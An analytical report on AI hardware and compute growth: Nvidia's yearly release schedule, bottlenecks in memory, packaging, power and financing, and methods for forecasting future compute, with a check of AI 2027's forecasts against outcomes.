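| 32-bit speed (Epoch AI, 2023) | 35% | 16% |
| 16-bit speed per dollar (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 41% | 19% |
| Performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 49% | 22% |
| 16-bit speed (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 62% | 27% |
| Huang's law | 138% | 54% |

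The speed measures overstate what buyers gain, since newer chips also cost more. Per dollar, the estimates lie close together, at about a fifth.

The MIT study cannot show whether yearly releases have changed r, because it fits a single growth rate to almost two decades of data and only the last few chips came out under the new schedule. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trend will continue at the same pace, because lower precision and additional dies are short-term solutions that may soon bring diminishing returns.

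### The slow spread of new number formats

Lower precision speeds up a model only after developers have learned to use it, which can take longer than the wait for a new chip. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) examined 837 notable AI models released between 2008 and 2025. A language model searched the models' technical reports and code for the number format used in training, and found it for 272 models. It was wrong in eight of the 194 hand-labeled cases used to check it.

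Two 16-bit formats have spread widely enough to show a pattern. Half of new models used each format around its third year, and each became the default within five years. If 8-bit training follows the same path, it will be standard by about 2028, six years after Nvidia released the H100 with 8-bit support. Training at 4 bits may come next, but it is still hard to keep stable.

A yearly schedule brings the hardware forward by six months on average, which matters little to a developer who needs several more years to adopt its lower-precision format. The leading companies may adopt it faster than average. Epoch AI found that the models that used new formats early tended to be among those with the most training compute, and many recent leading models are missing from the data because their developers published few details. The delay also applies only to training. Providers can convert a finished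 model to lower precision for inference, and the 2026 benchmarks already ran large models at 4 bits.

### Whether yearly releases keep the rate high

So far, r has been treated as a fixed number that engineers deliver whatever the schedule. Defenders of yearly releases can reply that r now depends on a steady supply of new ideas, and that the schedule may help produce them.

Merritt, in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, reports how the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down a thousandfold gain in inference speed per GPU over about a decade:

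1,000 = 16 (number formats) × 12.5 (new instructions) × 2 (sparsity) × 2.5 (manufacturing)

Better manufacturing alone would have raised speed by less than 10% a year. Dally said that engineers could once rely on smaller transistors for most of their progress, but that each new processor now takes new inventions. He expected more gains from number formats, sparsity, and better circuits for memory and communication.

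Huang made a similar point about Rubin in January 2026. RTÉ quotes him as saying that Nvidia achieved the chip's "gigantic step up in performance" with only 1.6 times as many transistors, thanks to a proprietary data format. Ibarra and colleagues likewise credit co-design for Rubin's inference gains. If progress depends on fitting chips, switches and software together, a yearly schedule gives engineers more chances to correct a mismatch and lets them release a faster network card or a better exponential unit without waiting for the next architecture.

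This is plausible, but the historical evidence for it is weak. Nvidia achieved Dally's thousandfold gain while releasing new architectures about every two years on average, so such inventions did not require a yearly schedule. Dally said that the demands of fast-growing language models had set the pace. Number formats, the largest factor in his breakdown, also have little room left to improve. Without the gains from them, growth over the same decade would have been 51% a year instead of about 100%.

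The chips released since the change also show no clear break from the earlier trend. At 8 bits, the H100 was about 3.1 times as fast as the A100, the B200 was 2.5 times as fast as the H100, and Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the B200. Each step took roughly two years. Rubin's step is the largest of the three at 8 bits, but at 16 bits it is smaller than the step from the H100 to the B200. One new architecture since the switch is too little evidence to tell whether yearly releases have raised r or kept it from falling.

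## The case that factories, memory, power and money set the pace

Some analysts think that factories, power and money limit the growth of compute more than chip designs do, because easing those limits takes years of investment that doesn't follow Nvidia's release dates. On this view, the number of chips that enter service in a year is the lowest of several ceilings:

Chips in service = min(packaging, memory, wafers, power, money)

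Each term is the number of chips that one input would allow if the others were unlimited. When memory is the lowest term, a new packaging line adds no chips, and a new design adds chips only if it needs less memory per chip.

Nvidia's forecasts support this view. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, forecast revenue growth of about 70% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. She called the outlook "supply-constrained", said that customers' forecasts pointed to growth doubling, and expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that fiscal year. Kress became interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026, and she then raised the forecast to 75%, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026).

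If customers' forecasts imply that revenue would double, Nvidia expects to meet about seven eighths of demand (1.75 ÷ 2). The true shortfall may be smaller, because customers who fear short deliveries tend to order more than they need, and a seller benefits when its product seems scarce.

### Packaging and memory

TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon that connects them. In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's CoWoS, HBM and advanced logic wafers went into the 2025 chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It used estimated chip sales to calculate how many components the chips needed, then compared those amounts with supply when factories used them. TSMC makes the processor dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before.

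The four companies used more than 90% of CoWoS capacity and of HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks in 2025. The high shares alone are weak evidence for this, because almost all HBM and CoWoS goes to AI chips, so the four companies would take most of the supply even if it were plentiful. The low share for logic is more informative, because it means that AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers, without waiting for new factories.

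Prices and contracts are better evidence of scarcity, and they suggest that the bottleneck has moved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025, after which TSMC's expansion eased it. The table shows year-end CoWoS capacity, using Epoch AI's figures through 2025 and a 2026 projection from the research firm TrendForce, cited in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*.

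| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 (projected) | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9 times |

TrendForce expected the shortfall in CoWoS to narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year.

The supply of HBM tightened as the packaging shortage eased. Chinese companies had bought large amounts of HBM in 2024, and Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December alone. New US export controls then closed off that market, but the four American designers soon took up the supply and used nearly all of it in the second half of 2025. By May 2026, all three HBM makers had effectively sold out. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines. Epoch AI expects the shortage to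 last through 2027.

Chip costs have shifted in the same way. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending grew from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%.

In 2026 the memory shortage began to affect Nvidia's profits. Kress said in August that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027. She forecast that Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the quarter ending in January 2027, then recover slightly as Nvidia raised its own prices. The margin fell less than she had forecast in the quarter to October, to 74.8% rather than 74%. The shortage limits computing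 power by reducing both the number of chips and the computing power that each dollar buys.

The supply of logic wafers may be the next constraint. With Rubin, Nvidia moves to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 already use, so the largest AI chip designers now compete for the same wafers.

### How far ahead Nvidia buys

Nvidia has backed its forecast of scarcity with purchases. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, its commitments for supply and production capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, mainly because it ordered more memory. They fall due as follows:

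| Fiscal year (ends in January) | Supply and capacity commitments |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 (from late July 2026) | $92 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion |

Nvidia's production costs in that quarter were $24 billion. At that rate, the commitments would cover almost three years of costs, or less if sales grow as planned. The commitments had reached $390 billion by November, according to Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Shilov puts the total at $540 billion, including Nvidia's commitments to customers.

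The purchases for fiscal 2029 cover early 2028 to January 2029, the period in which Nvidia plans to release Feynman. Nvidia has promised to buy parts and capacity for chips it hasn't released or even fully described, which shows how early a company must secure supply. But the dollar totals overstate the growth in physical supply, because some of the increase reflects higher memory prices and some of the capacity would otherwise have gone to rivals.

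Nvidia also pays suppliers to expand. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals that reserve capacity at nearly every stage of production through 2028. In November Nvidia (2026) announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates (the boards on which chip packages sit), would expand its capacity dedicated to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Kinsus expects to start production in the second half of 2027 and to reach the extra capacity in the third quarter of 2028. *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Supply Chain Market, 2026) describes two other deals. The packaging company SPIL will add capacity by mid-2029 with several billion dollars from Nvidia, and agreements worth nearly $3 billion support new Amkor plants in Arizona and South Korea.

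Nvidia plans to release both Rubin Ultra and Feynman between the signing of the SPIL deal and its completion. Amkor's chief executive, Kevin Engel, said his company's investments would serve "multiple generations of AI platforms". The number of chips Nvidia can sell in 2028 therefore depends largely on decisions that it and its suppliers made in 2026, whatever design it has ready by then.

### Electricity

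Data center sites take about as long to build as chip factories. Huang told investors in August that land, power and the building shell were "often two to three years out", SiliconANGLE reported. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks construction through satellite images and permits, finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The two estimates may cover different periods, since developers often have to secure a grid connection and permits before construction begins.

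In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of the cost of securing 4.25 gigawatts for OpenAI at a campus in Ohio. Nvidia expects the first buildings to be ready in fiscal 2029, one and a half to two and a half years after the agreement, so OpenAI had to choose the size of the site before anyone knew how well the chips inside would perform. Nvidia estimates that the campus could hold about 1.5 million GPUs per generation and go through several upgrades over 20 years.

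Companies that planned early are nevertheless adding power quickly. Kress expected Nvidia's specialized cloud customers, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year before. Electricity thus limits compute mainly through lead times. A company that finds in 2026 that it needs another gigawatt may have to wait until 2028, and a faster chip schedule can't shorten that wait.

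### Money

The largest buyers are Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, often called hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts their capital spending at $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It projects $770 billion for the full year and more than $1 trillion for 2027. Nvidia expects the five largest to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027.

Even on Nvidia's figures, hyperscaler spending would grow by about 63% in 2027, less than the 75% growth Nvidia forecasts for its own revenue. To meet that forecast, Nvidia must win a larger share of those budgets or sell more to other customers, many of whom have less money. Kress said AI labs are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit can support.

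The hyperscalers are also nearing the limit of what they can pay for from income. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. To keep expanding, they would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England estimates they will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than double the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade credit ratings.

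In the November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warns that growing links between lenders, technology companies and investors make stress in one area more likely to spread to another. The committee was assessing risks to the financial system, and did not find that AI companies had run out of credit.

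Financing can become circular when Nvidia supports its own customers. It has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs and guaranteed up to $105 billion of obligations at the Ohio campus, where OpenAI will use almost only Nvidia hardware. Kress expected labs that rely on Nvidia's balance sheet to provide about a quarter of its business in the following year. She acknowledged that some would call this circular, but said the risk was limited because Nvidia could move the hardware to other customers. That protects Nvidia if one lab fails, but it would help much less if doubts about AI profits reduced demand everywhere at once.

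For now, money seems to limit growth less than memory or power does. In an August 2026 study of Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI's Campbell Hutcheson judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to leading labs getting more compute. Demand also gives lenders a reason to keep lending. In an opinion piece for Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing three- to fourfold. But credit can tighten much faster than the physical limits, since investors can stop buying bonds within weeks.

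### What a yearly schedule does to scarce inputs

The limits described so far depend on chip design, because a new chip can raise or lower the amount of each input that a unit of compute requires.

For memory, the effect depends on the kind of release. The table shows each chip's HBM divided by its 8-bit speed in H100-equivalents. The Rubin Ultra figure assumes that the chip's planned doubling of 4-bit speed also applies at 8 bits.

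| Chip | Kind of release | HBM per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | New architecture | 80 GB |
| H200 | Mid-cycle upgrade | 141 GB |
| B200 | New architecture | 77 GB |
| B300 | Mid-cycle upgrade | 115 GB |
| Rubin | New architecture | 33 GB |
| Rubin Ultra (planned) | Mid-cycle upgrade | 57 GB |

Each upgrade needs at least 50% more memory per unit of compute than the chip it improves on. If HBM supply limits production and Nvidia switches from the B200 to the B300, the same memory supply yields a third less 8-bit compute. The extra memory still helps with inference, but a yearly upgrade during a memory shortage can slow the growth of training compute. The comparison is approximate because a gigabyte of the HBM4 in Rubin may take more factory capacity than a gigabyte of older HBM.

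Packaging has a similar problem. Rubin Ultra's four dies need roughly twice the area of Rubin's two, so a packaging line would produce about half as many units. Since each unit is twice as fast, the line's total compute output would stay about the same.

Each changeover also takes time. Processor dies enter production about 16 weeks before shipment, almost a third of the interval between yearly releases, so TSMC must start making a new chip while customers are still buying the old one. Suppliers then need time to increase production. Kress expected growth in sales to hyperscalers to pick up again only as the supply of Rubin grew.

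Finally, new racks may not suit existing buildings. Including its share of cooling and other equipment, a 72-GPU Rubin rack needs about 245 kilowatts, compared with 144 to 180 for the two Blackwell generations. A hall designed for Blackwell could power only about 60% to 75% as many Rubin racks. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so each rack position also needs stronger cooling. A developer who expects a new rack design every year must either pay for spare capacity in advance or rebuild later.

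### The reply, and a one-gigawatt site

Defenders of the yearly schedule can accept all these limits and reply that scarcity makes new chips more important. Nvidia's argument about power applies to any input that is fixed for now:

New capacity = amount of the scarce input × compute per unit of that input

A company whose new chips arrive late can make up for it by installing more of the old ones, but only if it has enough power to run them.

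A one-gigawatt site can run 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at 2 to 2.5 kilowatts each. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per GPU, they provide 1 to 1.25 million H100-equivalents. Rubin GPUs need about 3.4 kilowatts each, so the site can run only about 294,000 of them, but each provides 8.75 H100-equivalents. Their total is about 2.6 million, more than twice the compute from the same grid connection.

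The gain differs if money or memory is fixed rather than power. Nvidia says it can earn about $25 billion per gigawatt with Blackwell and $40 billion with Rubin, so a buyer with $25 billion could fill only five eighths of a one-gigawatt site with Rubin. If memory were fixed, the buyer could have as many Rubin GPUs as Blackwell Ultra GPUs, because each carries 288 gigabytes.

| Fixed input | Blackwell Ultra (H100-equivalents) | Rubin (H100-equivalents) | Gain |
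|---|---|---|---|
| HBM for 400,000–500,000 GPUs | 1–1.25 million | 3.5–4.4 million | 3.5 times |
| One gigawatt | 1–1.25 million | 2.6 million | 2.1–2.6 times |
| $25 billion paid to Nvidia | 1–1.25 million | 1.6 million | 1.3–1.6 times |

At this site, power would replace memory as the limit before the owner had installed all 400,000 to 500,000 Rubin GPUs in the first row, because they would need 1.4 to 1.7 gigawatts. The gain for a fixed budget is the smallest because Nvidia charges more for a chip that makes better use of scarce power. This gain may be somewhat larger than shown, because the $40 billion includes products, such as separate inference chips, that some buyers may not want. At 16 bits, the new chips would change the site's computing power by only −6% to +18%.

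For 8-bit and 4-bit work, the reply is therefore right about Rubin. If Rubin had come a year late, a one-gigawatt site due to open in late 2026 would have started with 1.3 to 1.6 million fewer H100-equivalents. But Rubin would have come at about the same time on the old schedule. The yearly schedule added Blackwell Ultra, which gives the same site no more 8-bit compute than Blackwell did. Rubin Ultra would not add any either under Nvidia's 2025 plans, which left speed per watt unchanged. Scarcity raises the value of chips that use less of the scarce input, and so far these have been the new architectures.

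The reply also weakens over longer periods, because factories and sites can expand. From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, 8-bit speed per package grew almost ninefold. TrendForce projects that TSMC's CoWoS capacity will have grown about as much in only three years, from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, although larger packages have used up part of that increase.

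## How forecasters turn chip roadmaps into estimates of future compute

Forecasts of compute usually start from past growth, planned chip production, planned electricity or the scarcest input. All except those based on past growth need a chip roadmap to estimate how much computing power each future chip, or each watt, will provide.

### Extending a measured trend

The simplest method assumes that growth continues at its past rate. It needs a starting amount, C₀, and a yearly growth factor, g:

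Compute after t years = C₀ × g^t

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by Epoch AI, found that the 16-bit speed of the leading AI supercomputers had grown 2.5 times a year, because the number of chips and the performance per chip had each grown 1.6 times a year. xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips, and five more years of growth at 1.6 times a year would give about 2 million. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes the full projection for June 2030 of 2 million chips, a cost of $200 billion and a power demand of 9 gigawatts.

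The result depends heavily on what the forecaster measures and from which year. Epoch AI has published at least three growth rates for computing power:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Installed Nvidia chips, since 2019 | 2.3 times | 28 times |
| Installed chips of all major makers, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 119 times |
| New capacity of all major makers, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 39 times |

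The highest forecast is more than four times the lowest. The 3.3 rate includes 2023, when new capacity grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI's estimate. The 3.3 rate can't last if new capacity now grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, because the growth rate of the stock gradually approaches that of new capacity. A forecaster who extends the 3.3 rate is assuming that sales growth will speed up again.

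### Multiplying production by performance per chip

A forecaster can model the causes of growth more directly by estimating chip production and chip performance separately. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, did this for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress through the end of 2027. Dean measured production as the total area of the processors, because newer chips are larger and use more manufacturing capacity:

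New capacity = total chip area × performance per unit of area

In the forecast, area grows by a factor of 1.65 a year and performance per unit of area by a factor of 1.35, for a combined factor of about 2.2 a year (Dean uses 2.25). The table shows the yearly figures, with both inputs measured relative to an H100.

| Year | Chip area (H100-sized chips) | Performance per unit of area | New capacity (H100-equivalents) | Stock at year-end |
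|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 0.9 | 5 million | 8.5 million |
| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million | 18 million |
| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million | 40 million |
| 2027 | 25 million | 2.4 | 60 million | 100 million |

The 1.35 rate is an older Epoch AI trend, which Dean checked against Nvidia's expected chips. Dean predicted that Rubin would be 2.4 times as fast as the B200 at 16 bits, based on a die 1.2 times as large, a 1.7-fold gain from TSMC's 3-nanometer process and a 1.1-fold gain from other improvements, though these factors multiply to only 2.2. At the predicted speed, Rubin would be six times as fast as the H100 with 2.4 times the area, or 2.5 times as fast per unit of area. Growing 1.35 times a year for three years gives about the same figure.

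Dean expected packaging and HBM capacity each to double every year. Newer chips are harder to package and need taller memory stacks, so Dean divided the doubling by 1.2 and estimated that chip production would grow about 1.65 times a year. Dean did not expect wafer supply to limit production before 2028, because AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's advanced production lines in 2023. After 2027, wafer supply was expected to slow production growth to about 1.25 times a year.

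The method's weak point is that small errors in the rates compound. If the true rates were 1.5 and 1.8 instead of 1.35 and 1.65, new capacity after three years would be 78% higher than forecast. The method also assumes that area is a good guide to everything a chip needs. That assumption fails when an upgrade such as the B300 adds scarce memory but no dies.

### Converting gigawatts into chips

Companies often announce data centers in gigawatts, without saying which chips will go inside. Forecasters then need the roadmap to convert power into compute:

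Compute = (power ÷ power per chip) × performance per chip

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that global AI capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. As a check, it calculates how many chips the world's most advanced lithography machines could print. About 700 machines could in theory supply 780 to 870 gigawatts of chips from 2026 onwards, well above the forecast.

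Growth from 30 to 370 gigawatts over five years multiplies power by about 12, but the growth in compute also depends on how efficient future chips are. If performance per watt across all installed chips rises by a factor of 1.28 each year, the rate Epoch AI measured from 2010 to 2024, compute grows about 42-fold. At a factor of 1.5 each year, it grows about 94-fold, so forecasts based on the same construction plans can differ by more than a factor of two.

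Past figures need the same conversion. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how the institute turns these figures into chips:

1. It decides what the gigawatts measure. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they refer to the computing equipment alone, and a 10% chance that they include cooling and other losses.
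2. It matches each year's added power to the chips Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing for a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between a sale and the chip's first use. OpenAI mostly rents under long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the older chips stay in use.
3. It divides the power by the amount each GPU needs. An H100 uses 1,275 watts including its share of the server, and a GB200 uses 1,833. Other equipment adds about 14%, for totals of 1,453 and 2,090 watts.
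4. It converts the GPUs to H100-equivalents, counting each GB200 as 2.53.

By the end of 2025, this gives OpenAI roughly 1.5 Hopper GPUs for every Blackwell. The next table shows how much the mix matters.

| Chips in OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts | H100-equivalents per megawatt | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Only Hopper | 688 | 1.3 million |
| Estimated mix | 945 | 1.8 million |
| Only Blackwell | 1,211 | 2.3 million |

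Epoch AI's full model, which also includes older A100s and the uncertainty in each input, gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The lag alone can lower the result by 17% or raise it by 16%. A longer lag means more of the power went to Hopper chips bought before Blackwell was widely available. The lag matters most just after a new architecture arrives, when chips sold a few months apart differ most in efficiency.

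Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the spending rate at the end of the year by the hourly rental price of a GPU gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate from power. The two estimates differ more for the end of 2024, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

Mixing up definitions of power can cause a larger error than the lag does. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that the chips in its sales database would alone draw more than 10 gigawatts. A complete data center needs about twice as much power as its chips, so the same hardware would appear as more than 20 gigawatts in a forecast of site power.

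### Finding the tightest limit

Forecasters can also look for the lowest ceiling, as with yearly chip supply. The best-known example is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024, when training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year. It asked how large a single training run could be in 2030:

Largest training run = min(power, chips, data, latency)

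Each term here is a number of operations, not chips. Latency means the unavoidable delays in a training run, which occur because a model must finish one update before starting the next.

| Input | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power (several US sites linked together) | 2–45 gigawatts | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
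| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency | – | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

A training run of that size would use 5,000 times as much compute as the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power required by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 6 gigawatts.

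The analysis projected that US data center power capacity would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030 and that other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The largest company might have a third of that and use 80% of its share, or about 8 gigawatts, for one run. That is enough for the run only because of the fourfold gain in chip efficiency, without which it would need more than 20 gigawatts.

This method can fail if the forecaster misjudges the one input that sets the limit, however good the other estimates are. Uncertainty also lowers the expected result. Suppose two independent inputs each have an even chance of allowing more than 100 units. There is only a one in four chance that both will, so the lower of the two will probably be below 100. Companies respond to shortages by expanding supply.

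Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 follow-up, again judged that growth could continue to 2030. According to the report, the most credible reasons for a different outcome are changes in investor sentiment, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI that automates research.

### From Nvidia's revenue to computing power

Forecasters can make a more current estimate from Nvidia's quarterly results by multiplying spending by price-performance, the amount of computing power a dollar buys. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion, 2.1 times as much as a year earlier. If price-performance stayed the same over that year, Nvidia sold 2.1 times as much computing power. If it rose 49%, in line with Epoch AI's trend, Nvidia sold 3.1 times as much (2.1 × 1.49).

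The trend is a poor guide for this year because price-performance rises in jumps. Epoch AI found that it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Buyers had largely completed that move by October 2025. A year later, most of Nvidia's revenue still came from Blackwell, while Rubin had brought in $20 billion, about 19% of data-center revenue.

A better estimate applies the improvement only to Rubin. On Nvidia's own figures for revenue per gigawatt, a dollar spent on Rubin buys 1.3 to 1.6 times as much 8-bit compute as one spent on Blackwell Ultra. With r as that ratio:

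Growth = 2.1 × (0.81 + 0.19 × r)

| Assumption | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---|
| Flat price-performance | 2.1 times |
| Improvement from Rubin only | 2.2–2.3 times |
| 49% yearly trend | 3.1 times |

Epoch AI's rate of 2.5 for all chipmakers lies between the last two rows. It covers the period since 2024, so it includes the jump to Blackwell. It also includes companies such as Broadcom, whose sales may grow faster than Nvidia's.

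Revenue is an imperfect measure of chip sales, partly because it includes networking equipment, which Epoch AI says has made up 15% to 20% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. If networking's share rose from 15% to 20% over the year, revenue from computing products would have grown only 2.0 times. Prices per chip are also uncertain. Using its revenue model, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, about 15% fewer than the 3 million Nvidia disclosed.

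Memory costs can make Nvidia's revenue grow faster than the compute it sells. At $15 per gigabyte, the B300's extra memory adds roughly $1,500 to its production cost, or about $6,000 to its price if Nvidia keeps its usual 75% margin, without increasing its 8-bit compute. Higher memory prices have the same effect on a chip whose design hasn't changed. If they raised Nvidia's prices by 10%, revenue growth of 2.1 times would mean only 1.9 times as much compute. If Nvidia absorbs the cost and accepts a lower margin, revenue still tracks compute. Nvidia's forecast of a lower margin suggests that it will absorb part of the increase.

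Quarters of different lengths can also distort growth estimates. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter after October, 12% more than in the quarter ending in October. But the later quarter has an extra week, as secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes, so weekly revenue would grow by only about 4%.

The same method gives a forecast for fiscal 2028, when Nvidia expects revenue to grow 75%. If nearly all sales moved from Blackwell to Rubin between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2028, compute would grow 2.3 to 2.8 times. The true figure should be somewhat lower, because part of fiscal 2027's revenue already came from Rubin. A 10% price increase would lower the range to 2.1–2.5 times.

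### What a late generation does to the forecast

A delay to a new chip generation affects a forecast because customers buy older chips while they wait. Suppose spending grows 75% a year and a new generation, due in January 2027, provides 1.5 times as much compute per dollar as the old one. The new chips make up half of sales in their first six months and all sales after that. The table shows new capacity in units, with 100 units equal to the compute buyers would get in the first half of 2027 if they bought only old chips.

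| Release | New capacity in 2027 | New capacity in 2028 | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 323 | 610 | 933 |
| Six months late | 265 (−18%) | 610 | 875 (−6%) |
| Twelve months late | 232 (−28%) | 566 (−7%) | 798 (−14%) |

The loss is large in the first year but small over two years, because spending keeps growing and most purchases come after the new chip arrives. The installed stock falls by an even smaller percentage, since it also includes chips from earlier years.

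The loss is greater where power is the limit. If the power available grows 75% a year and the new chip provides 2.3 times as much compute per watt, a six-month delay reduces the two-year total by 11% and a twelve-month delay by 25%. Spending could also change, because some customers may wait for the new chip and factories that have already switched over may be unable to make more of the old one. Either would increase the first year's loss.

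A delay also distorts measured growth. In this example, 2026 sales consist only of old chips. If the new chip arrives on time, new capacity grows 2.4 times in 2027 and 1.9 times in 2028. If it arrives a year late, new capacity grows 1.8 times in 2027 and 2.4 times in 2028. A forecaster who extrapolated from a single year could mistake the delay for a lasting slowdown, or the recovery for a lasting acceleration.

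AI 2027's forecast is sensitive to Rubin for the same reason. In the forecast, average performance per unit of area rises from 1.64 in 2026 to 2.4 in 2027. If it stayed at 1.64 throughout 2027, new capacity that year would be 41 million H100-equivalents rather than 60 million, and the stock would reach about 81 million rather than 100 million.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Much of Dean's April 2025 forecast can now be checked. The table compares it with later estimates, mostly from Epoch AI. The outcomes for Rubin come from Nvidia's specifications and SemiAnalysis' cost figures.

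| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New capacity in 2025 compared with 2024 | 2.2 times | 2.7 times |
| Stock at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | About 20 million |
| Power of all AI data centers, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | 20–30 gigawatts |
| OpenAI's average compute in 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 1 million | 0.9–1.1 million |
| Rubin's speed compared with the H100, 16 bits | 6 times | 4 times |
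| Rubin's speed compared with the H100, 8 bits | 6 times | 8.75 times |
| Power per Rubin GPU, including its share of the site | 3.3 kilowatts | 3.4 kilowatts |
| Largest training run by early 2026 | 4×10²⁷ FLOP | 5×10²⁶ FLOP (largest known) |

The 20 million is approximate. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Nvidia's chips made up about two thirds of the total. Dean's forecast of the stock came close partly because two errors offset each other. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which puts it at about 7 million at the start of the year. Dean started from 8.5 million but expected the stock only to double.

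Dean's starting estimate was high because of the chips attributed to companies other than Nvidia. Dean credited Nvidia with 1.2 million H100-equivalents in 2023, close to the 1.1 million in Epoch AI's quarterly data, but assumed that Nvidia had only 60% of the market. That brought the total to 2 million, with 800,000 from other companies. Epoch AI's data for that year include about 200,000 from Google and do not cover the smaller makers.

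Growth was faster than forecast mainly because factories expanded faster. TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 1.9 times in 2025, compared with Dean's forecast of 1.65 times after the adjustment for difficulty. If the stock also grew 2.6 times in 2026, the rate Epoch AI reported for 8-bit compute in November, it would end the year at about 52 million, compared with the forecast of 40 million.

Dean's prediction for Rubin was too high at 16 bits and too low at 8 bits, because Nvidia put most of the improvement into lower precision. Forecasters who use chip roadmaps therefore have to predict which number formats designers will favor as well as how fast the chips will be. Dean's power forecast was too low because it assumed about 750 watts per H100-equivalent in 2025, while Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply almost 1,100, even before counting cooling.

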